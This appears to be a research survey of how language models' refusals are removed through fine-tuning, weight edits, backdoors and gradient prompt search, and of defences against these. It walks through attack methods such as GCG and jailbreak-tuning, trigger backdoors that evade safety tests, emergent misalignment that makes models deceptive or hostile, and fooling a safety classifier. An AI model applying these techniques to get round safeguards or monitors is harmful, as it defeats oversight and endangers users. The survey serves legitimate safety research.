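In 2023, three papers showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did so with between 10 and 100 harmful examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used 340 examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and reported a 95% success rate. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained adapters for Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, including the largest at 70 billion parameters, and reduced the refusal rate to below 1%. The results cover both closed and open-weight models, but those models are now several generations old.

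Harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals even when they make up a small share of the training set. In their work on poisoning and model size, Bowen and colleagues combined harmful examples with jailbreak instructions, a method they call jailbreak-tuning. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, notes that the method worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. When 2% of the training data was harmful, it cut refusals by up to 95.8% on standard safety tests.

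### Reinforcement learning with a reversed reward

With reinforcement learning, an attacker doesn't have to supply compliant answers, because the model writes its own. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, all at Microsoft, 2026) takes a method that developers use to improve safety and reverses what it rewards. Training still favours responses that score above their group's average, but the grading model gives higher scores to those that follow a harmful request, break safety policy and go into detail. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps the trained model keep its other abilities.

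Training on a single prompt was enough to remove refusals. The prompt was a fairly mild request for misinformation that didn't mention violence or illegal activity. The experiments covered 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On a test covering 44 categories of harmful request, the original model answered 13% of requests. The retrained model answered 93% overall and at least 60% in every category.

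Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses safety behaviour that all the categories share. Their work on image generators fits this explanation. After they trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on sexual prompts, the share of harmful images it produced for such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing prompts was smaller and less consistent. A language model can already answer most harmful requests, so removing its refusals makes all those answers available at once. An image model may never have learned to draw some kinds of harmful image.

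The result shows that safety training can be fragile once someone retrains the model. Microsoft (2026) cautioned in a blog post that the result doesn't show today's safety training to be ineffective, since that training reduces harmful output in many real deployments. The largest of the 15 models had 20 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about leading companies' much larger closed models.

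### Direct changes to the weights

Removing the refusal direction from the weights is often called abliteration, and people have published many abliterated models. Another method, *TwinBreak*, deletes the weights it identifies as most responsible for safety behaviour. To find them, it compares the model's activations on pairs of prompts that are similar in wording and content, except that one is harmful and the other harmless. *TwinBreak* reports success rates of 89% to 98%. Customers of a fine-tuning service cannot use either method.

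Halloran (April 2026) compared jailbreak-tuning with removal of the refusal direction by applying both to the same six open-weight models. Three were ordinary chat or instruction models and three reasoning models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After jailbreak-tuning | After removal of the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
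| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

Each method left fewer refusals than the other in three of the six models. Neither brought the refusal rate close to the under 1% that Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023, although the test requests and the training differed. Even before any alteration, the two DeepSeek models refused fewer than half of the requests, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't prove tampering.

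### What happens to general ability

Removing a model's refusals can also make its answers worse, and some methods do more damage than others. Halloran tested the six models on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Scores fell by an average of 13.4% after jailbreak-tuning and 2.2% after removing the refusal direction. The largest losses were in following instructions, where jailbreak-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 79.9 to 30.9, while removing the refusal direction raised it slightly to 80.3.

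Jailbreak-tuned models also made up more facts. When they summarised transcripts of council meetings, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points. Removing the direction instead lowered that share by 1.7 points. On requests for help with cyberattacks, jailbreak-tuning made three of the six models less useful than the originals, while removing the direction made all six at least slightly more useful. Halloran concludes that changing the weights directly produces the more dangerous models.

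Russinovich and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored each method by multiplying a model's attack success rate by the share of its general ability that it kept. Averaged across models, their reinforcement learning scored 81% with a full set of prompts and 79% with the single prompt, compared with 69% for abliteration and 58% for *TwinBreak*. Retrained models usually scored within a few percent of the originals on general ability.

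Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the disagreement. Halloran's training set was 98% passages from books, which are poor practice for following instructions, so much of the lost ability may have come from these harmless passages. Russinovich and colleagues trained the model on its own responses and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour. They also compared their method with abliterated models that other people had published, which vary in quality. Even so, their single-prompt training lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score for following instructions from 0.69 to 0.59, although its score for general knowledge rose slightly. An attacker can remove most refusals and keep most of a model's ability, but the evidence doesn't establish that one route is always better.

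### Whether newer models are harder to change

Removing the refusal direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones, according to the developer of a newer method that directly adjusts the weights so that harmful prompts produce internal outputs like those for harmless prompts. Li and colleagues similarly found that weight-editing attacks that succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern ones, though their conclusion isn't specific to refusals.

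*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. Four pairs, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was a pair of smaller Qwen models. Young edited every model with the same prompts and the same number of search attempts, then counted how many of 972 new harmful requests it still refused. After methods that remove a direction, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. After the newer method, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above.

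Of these differences, only the increase for OLMo after direction-based methods was clearly larger than the variation expected between repeated runs. The choice of test requests could also reverse a result. After direction-based methods, newer Gemma refused more than older Gemma overall, but the whole increase came from requests for malicious code, and it refused less on the public test sets.

Resistance may also be unrelated to safety training. In some architectures, including the Gemma and OLMo models, each layer rescales its output after the edited weights have acted on it, which can restore part of the removed direction. Later layers may also compensate for an edit. A developer who saw refusals survive could easily credit better safety training when a more careful edit would have removed them. Young allowed each method only 100 search attempts, so the figures don't measure what an attacker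 could do with more attempts.

### Erasure by harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on harmless tasks and then tested them on harmful requests. The table gives the share of those requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 1.8% |
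| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 88.9% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning probably weakens refusals by changing how the model starts its answers. Every example in a summarising dataset starts with a summary rather than a refusal, so training makes compliant openings more probable in general. Qi and colleagues support this account with their finding that harmful answers stayed rare when fine-tuning kept the probabilities of the first few tokens close to the original model's. But it doesn't explain why training on summaries did so much more damage than training on mathematics, or why Gemma was hardly affected.

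Li and colleagues' more recent experiments confirm that entirely harmless examples can weaken the safety behaviour of instruction-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes a chat model on its own patient summaries should therefore repeat the refusal tests afterwards, even if it trusts every record. Staff would be unlikely to notice the weaker safety behaviour in daily use, because the model would summarise better. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Llama's summarisation score rose from 25.5 to 51.7.

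Harmless data can also restore refusals. Halloran took the six models whose refusal direction had been removed and trained them on 243,000 ordinary instructions and answers. All six then refused more often, and one refused more often than it had before the removal. The dataset was synthetic, so it may have included some refusals written by other models. The effect of harmless fine-tuning depends on both the data and the model's prior state.

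An attacker can use further training to weaken a model's refusals deliberately. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including versions of Gemini and GPT, by fine-tuning them on harmless examples designed to disrupt the usual pattern of a refusal. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data didn't account for the drop. A provider that checks only whether uploaded examples are harmful would have little reason to reject such a dataset.

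### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, a wider change than the loss of refusals, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues named it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone wasn't the cause.

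A model that has lost its refusals gives a harmful answer when the user asks for one, and otherwise behaves much as before. A model with emergent misalignment can give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question, yet it may still refuse many openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found this difference when they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. A test that only counts refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment, so an examiner also has to ask ordinary questions and check the answers for hostility, deception or dangerous advice.

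Both changes affected behavior well beyond what the training data covered. In the single-prompt experiment, models began complying with many kinds of harmful request, but their compliance doesn't show that they had become hostile.

The training affected more than refusals. Russinovich and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 in the original model to 5.96 after single-prompt training, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. This contrasts with the finding that a model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. Both findings could be right, because the rating a model writes may differ from what its activations encode.

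### Refusals that disappear only with a trigger

A simple safety test will expose a model whose refusals have been removed, which makes it hard for an attacker to distribute one undetected. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023), Cao, Cao and Chen made the loss of refusals depend on a trigger, so that the model would pass a safety evaluation and answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They also reported that this kind of removal survived later safety training better than removal without a trigger, which a developer can often reverse by training the model to refuse again.

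This attack combines a backdoor with alignment erasure. The training data must teach the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger, so the refusals serve the same purpose as the clean examples in any other backdoor. Qi and colleagues reproduced the basic method with 100 harmful requests answered by refusals and another 100 that contained a trigger and had compliant answers. When test requests contained the trigger, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 90.9% of them and Gemma 1.1 7B to 82.3%.

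Emergent misalignment can also depend on a trigger, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of clean and poisoned data. A model trained to lose its refusals when it sees a trigger can also give harmful answers slightly more often without it. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger rose from 1.5% to 7.6% in Llama, enough that a careful comparison with the original model could raise suspicion. In Gemma it rose from 1.8% to 2.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

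## Protecting refusals against further training

The available defences depend on who runs the training. The provider of a fine-tuning service can screen the data, change the loss, mix in safety examples and test the finished model before the customer gets access. A developer that publishes its weights can act only before release because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, neither access rules nor filters on inputs and outputs can protect a model that anyone can download.

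Providers can start by screening uploads for harmful text, but harmless examples can also weaken refusals. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ten harmless questions and answers, using a procedure designed to weaken refusals, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 22%.

### A loss that protects the first tokens

Qi and colleagues, who traced the weakness of refusals to the first few tokens of a reply, designed a loss that limits how far training can change the probabilities of those tokens. For each token in a training answer, let r be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The new loss multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

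factor = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where β sets how strongly to protect that position. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable, the factor shrinks. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, so r is 10. If this is the third token of the answer, the factor is 2/101, or about 0.02, and further training hardly raises the probability. If it is the thirtieth, the factor is 0.89 and training continues almost normally.

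The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer after fine-tuning with each loss. The obedience examples contained no openly harmful content.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary loss | Llama 2 7B, protected | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary loss | Gemma 1.1 7B, protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedience examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
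| Backdoor examples, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The models still learned their tasks. Llama's score for writing database queries rose from 14.9 before fine-tuning to 98.5 with the protected loss and 99.1 with the ordinary one. The protected loss lowered scores most in school mathematics, where Llama scored 37.4 instead of 41.7.

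*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens rather than positions. It compares a safety-trained Qwen model with its base model on harmful questions, selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those tokens during fine-tuning. Either method works only if the provider controls the loss, because someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss.

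### Filtering training examples by their gradients

A provider can also leave the training loss unchanged and remove the most damaging examples. In *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the provider first fine-tunes on the customer's whole upload and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the customer gets it. Otherwise, the provider scores every example, drops the worst ones and trains again from the original model.

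The scoring requires a measure of safety that has a gradient. The team gives the model one harmful request and takes the difference between its scores for two possible first words, one typical of refusals and one typical of agreement. Call this difference S. Then

harm score = (gradient of the example's loss) · (gradient of S)

A training step moves the weights against the example's loss gradient, so it changes S by roughly −η times the harm score, where η is the learning rate. In a model with two weights where the gradient of S is (1, 2), an example with gradient (3, 1) has a harm score of 5, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers S by about 0.5. An example with gradient (2, −1) has a harm score of 0 and leaves S unchanged. Because the score depends on how an example changes the weights, it can identify examples that look harmless but weaken refusals.

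In the main tests, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 conversation summaries mixed with 100 bad examples. The table gives the attack success rate for three kinds of bad example. This rate was at most 4% before fine-tuning.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Obedience examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
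| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Added safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

GradShield was the only method that worked well on all three, though adding safety examples did better against toxic conversations. It also kept the rate at 1% or below in three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. When 90% of the training set was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training over the data, so it adds roughly 25% to the time of a four-pass job. Hu, Huang and colleagues argue that customers who upload heavily poisoned data would bear the cost of the repeated training.

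The main weakness is the initial safety test. The team assumes this test is accurate and leaves backdoors out of scope. A model that loses its refusals only when a trigger is present may pass, and the provider would then never score the examples.

### Replaying generated safety examples

Mixing refusals into the customer's data gives the model practice at refusing while it learns the new task. Developers rarely publish a model's original safety data, even for open-weight models, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate a substitute. They prompt it to write safety-related requests and answer them, then discard requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off topic. A second model checks the answers. Where the first model complied with a request it should have declined, they replace the answer with a safe one, which worked better than discarding the example.

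The team fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the training data. The table compares the generated examples with two public safety datasets by the average share of harmful responses on four safety test sets.

| Model | No safety examples | Aegis | BeaverTails | Generated examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
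| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

A poorly chosen safety dataset can evidently do more harm than using none. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public original safety data, and mixing in that data gave 0.6%, about the same as the generated substitute. Part of the benefit comes from new safety training rather than preservation, because the corrected answers teach the model to refuse requests it previously answered. Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

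These experiments used only harmless customer data, so the results apply to accidental damage. Deliberate attacks are harder to stop this way. In the GradShield tests, adding a different set of safety examples lowered the success rate of attacks using openly harmful data only from 98% to 93%. Li and colleagues found similar limits in two other defences that act during training. Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, reduced harmful outputs from 90% to 77.5% in Qwen3-4B. SaLoRA restricts an adapter's changes to directions that should have little effect on safety. It kept Qwen's refusal rate at 99% after harmless fine-tuning, but when 5% of the data was harmful, it lowered the attack success rate only from 94% to 88%.

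### Two defences compared on Llama 2

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the protected loss with their own method, TSC-GRPO, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They report attack success rates of 1.5% for the original model, 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 4.6% for the protected loss and 1.8% for TSC-GRPO. The first three figures are the same as in Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper, so only the TSC-GRPO figure is new.

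Unlike the protected loss, TSC-GRPO is applied before anyone fine-tunes the model, so a publisher of open weights could in principle use it too. It first trains a small network to recognise a harmful request from the model's activations, regardless of how the request is worded or how the reply begins. During reinforcement learning, the model then continues replies that have already started to comply with harmful requests. It loses reward for each new token whose activations still match the harmful request, so it gets more reward by switching to a refusal than by continuing to comply.

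The 1.8% may be unreliable because the training requests came from HEx-PHI, the collection that Qi and colleagues used to measure safety. If Zhou and colleagues also tested on HEx-PHI, as a fair comparison with the older figures would require, the model may have been trained on some of the test requests.

Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. The vulnerability clearly extends beyond it, since harmful examples raised the attack success rate to between 96% and 99% in all four models that the GradShield team tested. There is much less evidence that the defences work on other models. Zhou and colleagues applied TSC-GRPO to models with up to 14 billion parameters, but reported fine-tuning attacks only on Llama 2. Results from one model may not hold for others. An earlier paper had concluded from Llama-2-7B-Chat that a certain backdoor resists later refusal training.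 When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, refusal training cut the backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% in Qwen3-4B but raised it from 82% to 88% in Llama-3.2-3B. The 4.6% and 1.8% therefore show that both ideas can work, but we can't use them to predict the rate for a current model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, try to make published weights hard to retrain. Their method, TAR, simulates the attack before release. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard, fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less damage. The loss is

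total loss = λ × (safety loss after the simulated attack) + (loss on ordinary text and a penalty for changed activations)

TAR computes the gradient of the first term at the attacked copy's weights and applies it to the original weights. This avoids differentiating through every step of the simulated attack, which an exact gradient would require.

The choice of safety loss matters a lot. When the team trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss rose for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back. Training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over many tokens remained effective throughout the simulated attack.

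TAR's main results concern dangerous knowledge rather than refusals. The team used multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing gives 25%. On the biology questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without protection and 28.1% with TAR. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the protected model averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best rival method. The protection also lowered accuracy on other subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three protected versions.

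TAR made refusals only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

Another approach is to limit what a model can reveal once an attacker has removed its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training often leave it easy to recover. If the model never learned the material, a short round of fine-tuning can't recover it, and the attacker has to find the information and teach it to the model.

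Filtering the pretraining data protects only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email without training on rare documents, so filtering can't replace refusals for such requests. Someone who has the removed documents could also put them in the prompt. The developer has to decide what to remove before pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, so correcting a mistake in the filter could mean repeating that stage.

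### When the attacker changes the method

The main criticism of tamper-resistant models is that they resist the attacks their developers tried but fail against slightly different ones. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations for harmful material towards random noise. For RepNoise, they used the developers' own model, code and attack settings, and their only change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran each attack five times, and at two of the learning rates the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama 2 without the defence. An attacker could get the same result by repeating the attack a few times.

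TAR's protection against recovering biological knowledge also failed under some random seeds. Different training software, slightly different attack settings or another prompt format could change the results sharply.

Qi, Wei and colleagues want developers to state exactly which attacks a defence withstands. They compare this with how safes are rated, where one standard certifies that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also concede that current defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

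In an earlier version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR could resist as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims hundreds and cites the critics' study. They now acknowledge that resistance varies when attackers train adapters or use learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They reply that developers can patch such gaps individually, and that the results show progress is possible. RepNoise's developers had already warned that high learning rates could defeat their method. Patching is reasonable for a future release, but it can't protect a model that people have already downloaded.

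Attackers may be able to bypass a model's refusals without retraining it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known jailbreaking methods on models protected against harmful fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations at much lower cost than retraining it. TAR's developers explicitly left jailbreak prompts out of their threat model, so these attacks don't contradict their claims, but the attacks do limit what a publisher gains from the defence, since an attacker will use whichever method is cheapest.

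### Defences against attacks from another phase

In their survey, Li and colleagues group defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Most developers test a defence against attacks from the phase it was built for. Li and colleagues instead paired attacks and defences from different phases in five experiments, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and found that the defences rarely protected against attacks from another phase.

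Two of the experiments tested defenses against a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made the model answer harmful requests. Antidote, which deletes weights it identifies as harmful after fine-tuning, cut the backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. In the base version, it raised that rate from 64% to 98% and the rate of harmful answers without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Safe LoRA adjusts an adapter's changes to fit the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. It was more reliable, lowering the success rate in four of five models, but at best only from 62% to 36%. In a third experiment, on a backdoored adapter of the kind people share online, Safe LoRA lowered the success rate by at most about 4 percentage points from 90% or more. A fourth experiment tested a backdoor detector, which also performed poorly.

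In the last experiment, the team protected three models with each of three defences that act before fine-tuning, including RepNoise. They then planted a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into the numbers that the rest of the model processes. The triggers worked 98% to 100% of the time in all nine combinations of model and defence. However, the backdoor made the models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, while the defences are meant to preserve safety behaviour. The result therefore shows that they offer no general protection against tampering, but it is only weak evidence of how well they protect refusals.

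Li and colleagues recommend research on combining defences from different phases. A fine-tuning provider could combine them by hardening the model first, constraining the training and then repairing the result.

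## Using gradients to search for prompts that break a model

Defences against harmful fine-tuning are designed for attackers who want to change the weights. An attacker with a copy of the weights can instead leave them unchanged and use gradients to search for a prompt that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Verma and colleagues classified this as a training-time attack in 2024, although it involves no training.

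### The target reply

The best-known search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker appends a string of tokens, the suffix, to a request and chooses a target reply. The search then looks for a suffix that minimises

loss = −ln p(target reply, given the request and the suffix)

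This is the ordinary next-token loss, computed on a reply of the attacker's choosing. Only the suffix changes.

The target is the opening sentence of a reply, which agrees to help and repeats the request. A model that has started this way will usually go on to answer, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and each fits only one request. A one-word target such as "sure" would also be worse, because a suffix that asks for a joke instead would make that word likely, but the model would then tell a joke rather than answer the original request.

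### How GCG chooses tokens

An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by 1%, but can only change text by whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, which is too many to try. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to choose which replacements to try. A single backward pass estimates how the loss would change for every possible token at every position in the suffix.

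Take a toy chatbot that replies with either "hello" or "ahoy". The searcher wants "ahoy" and can add two words from a vocabulary of four, which the model represents as numbers: tea is 0, rope is 1, boat is 2 and whale is 6. If m is the sum of the two numbers, then

score = 3m − m²/2 − 3

p(ahoy) = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

The search starts with "tea tea", which has a score of −3 and gives "ahoy" a probability of 5%. At this point the score rises by 3 for each unit of m, so the gradient predicts a gain of 18 from "whale", 6 from "boat" and 3 from "rope". The search shortlists the top two and tests them with forward passes. "Whale" overshoots and leaves the score at −3, while "boat" raises it to 1. The search keeps "boat tea", which gives "ahoy" a probability of 73%.

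In the next round, the gradient again favours whale and boat as replacements for "tea". The best swap tested is "boat boat", which also scores 1. GCG accepts the best swap it has tested even if it doesn't improve the score, which helps here because the gradient now favours smaller numbers. The search therefore tries tea and rope, and "boat rope" reaches a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, the highest possible.

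The gradient's estimate for "whale" was far off because gradients describe only the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. The forward passes correct such errors. Real searches test a random sample of the shortlisted swaps in each round, for a total of about 256,000 candidates in a standard run.

Zou and colleagues first tried to make models produce 100 exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded with 88% of them on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 57% on Llama 2 7B. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, succeeded with 25% and 3%. It is nearly identical to GCG, but each round it picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there.

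They also searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests at once. On 100 new requests, it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. Suffixes tailored to one request each did worse on Llama 2, succeeding only 56% of the time. The shared search may have done better partly because it added requests one at a time, so it always continued from a suffix that already worked on at least one request.

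Early success rates can overstate how often attacks worked. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a follow-up that credits its scoring rule to Zou and colleagues, counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply was garbled or useless.

### Searching with softened tokens

Another approach makes the choice of token continuous by giving every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeding the model the weighted average. The searcher can then adjust the weights with ordinary gradient steps, but must finally pick one real token per position, which can make the prompt less effective. In the toy example, two positions that are each 75% tea and 25% whale add up to 3, the ideal total. Picking the heaviest token in each gives "tea tea", and the probability of "ahoy" drops from 82% to 5%. Researchers call this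 loss the projection gap. In Zou and colleagues' tests, two earlier methods of this kind produced none of the exact strings.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, reduced the gap by gradually forcing each blend towards a single token during the search. Their version, Soft-GCG, ran 33 times as fast as GCG and succeeded more often. Smaller models remained vulnerable, but larger ones resisted the attack. The team had only modest computing power, so the result doesn't show whether the larger models would also resist a longer search.

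*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) introduced GBRT, a method that uses softened tokens without a target reply. GBRT runs the backward pass through both a safety classifier and the model, and the loss is the classifier's probability that the model's own reply is safe. Randomly sampling the reply would normally block the gradient, because picking a token has no useful derivative. GBRT replaces each pick with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the token scores and returns a blend of tokens dominated by one.

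The team attacked a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA and collected 200 prompts with each method. The table gives the share of these prompts that were distinct and drew an unsafe reply, first according to the classifier used in the search and then according to a larger, separate classifier that saw only the reply.

| Source of prompts | Classifier used in the search | Separate classifier |
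| --- | --- | --- |
| GBRT | 71% | 12% |
| GBRT with a penalty for improbable prompts | 94% | 62% |
| A prompt-writing model trained by reinforcement learning | 10% | 12% |
| People | 1% | 4% |

The drop from 71% to 12% shows that plain GBRT often found prompts that fooled the classifier without making LaMDA misbehave. Some of the supposedly unsafe replies were harmless fragments. Many prompts were in German, probably because the classifier was less accurate in that language.

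Developers can use such prompts to improve a model. After Wichers and colleagues trained LaMDA to respond safely to 224 of them, a new GBRT search succeeded 2% of the time, down from 12%. They also point out that an attacker would need the model's weights to use GBRT, and could fine-tune the model to be harmful instead. Gradient search is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants a prompt for a model they can't retrain.

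An attacker who runs the model can alter the embedding layer's output directly instead of changing tokens. The altered output doesn't correspond to any text, so nobody can type it into a hosted chatbot. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) measured these attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A single gradient step succeeded on 12.6% of requests with Qwen3-4B and 18.6% with Llama 2 7B. Ten steps raised the rates to 35.6% and 49.3%.

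They then tried replacing the backward pass with a fitted linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations. On Qwen3-4B, single-step success fell to 6.8%, but the attack ran about twelve times as fast, so it produced roughly six times as many successes per second.

### Search methods designed by an AI agent

*Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that improved the search procedure itself. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing methods, along with a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote only programs that search for attack prompts, not the prompts themselves. It wrote a method, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times per run.

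The table compares the best existing method with the best one that an agent designed. Both had the same budget of arithmetic operations for each attack.

| Target model | What the attack had to achieve | Operations per attack | Best existing method | Best agent-designed method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Make the model label a harmful request as safe | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 47.5% | 80% |
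| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Make the model obey an instruction in untrusted text | 10¹⁸ | 82% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rates correspond to 19 and 32 successes. A second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different method, so the improvement wasn't due to chance.

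Meta-SecAlign is a Llama-based model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The attack only had to make it write one fixed word. The agent had never worked on this model or this task, and had developed its attack programs by forcing three other models to produce random tokens. The programs still worked well on Meta-SecAlign, but they needed its own gradients to find each prompt.

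The second comparison is fairer because the researchers also tuned the 25 strongest existing methods automatically, with 100 trials each. They describe no such tuning for the safeguard test, where the agent had 100 attempts to refine its own method.

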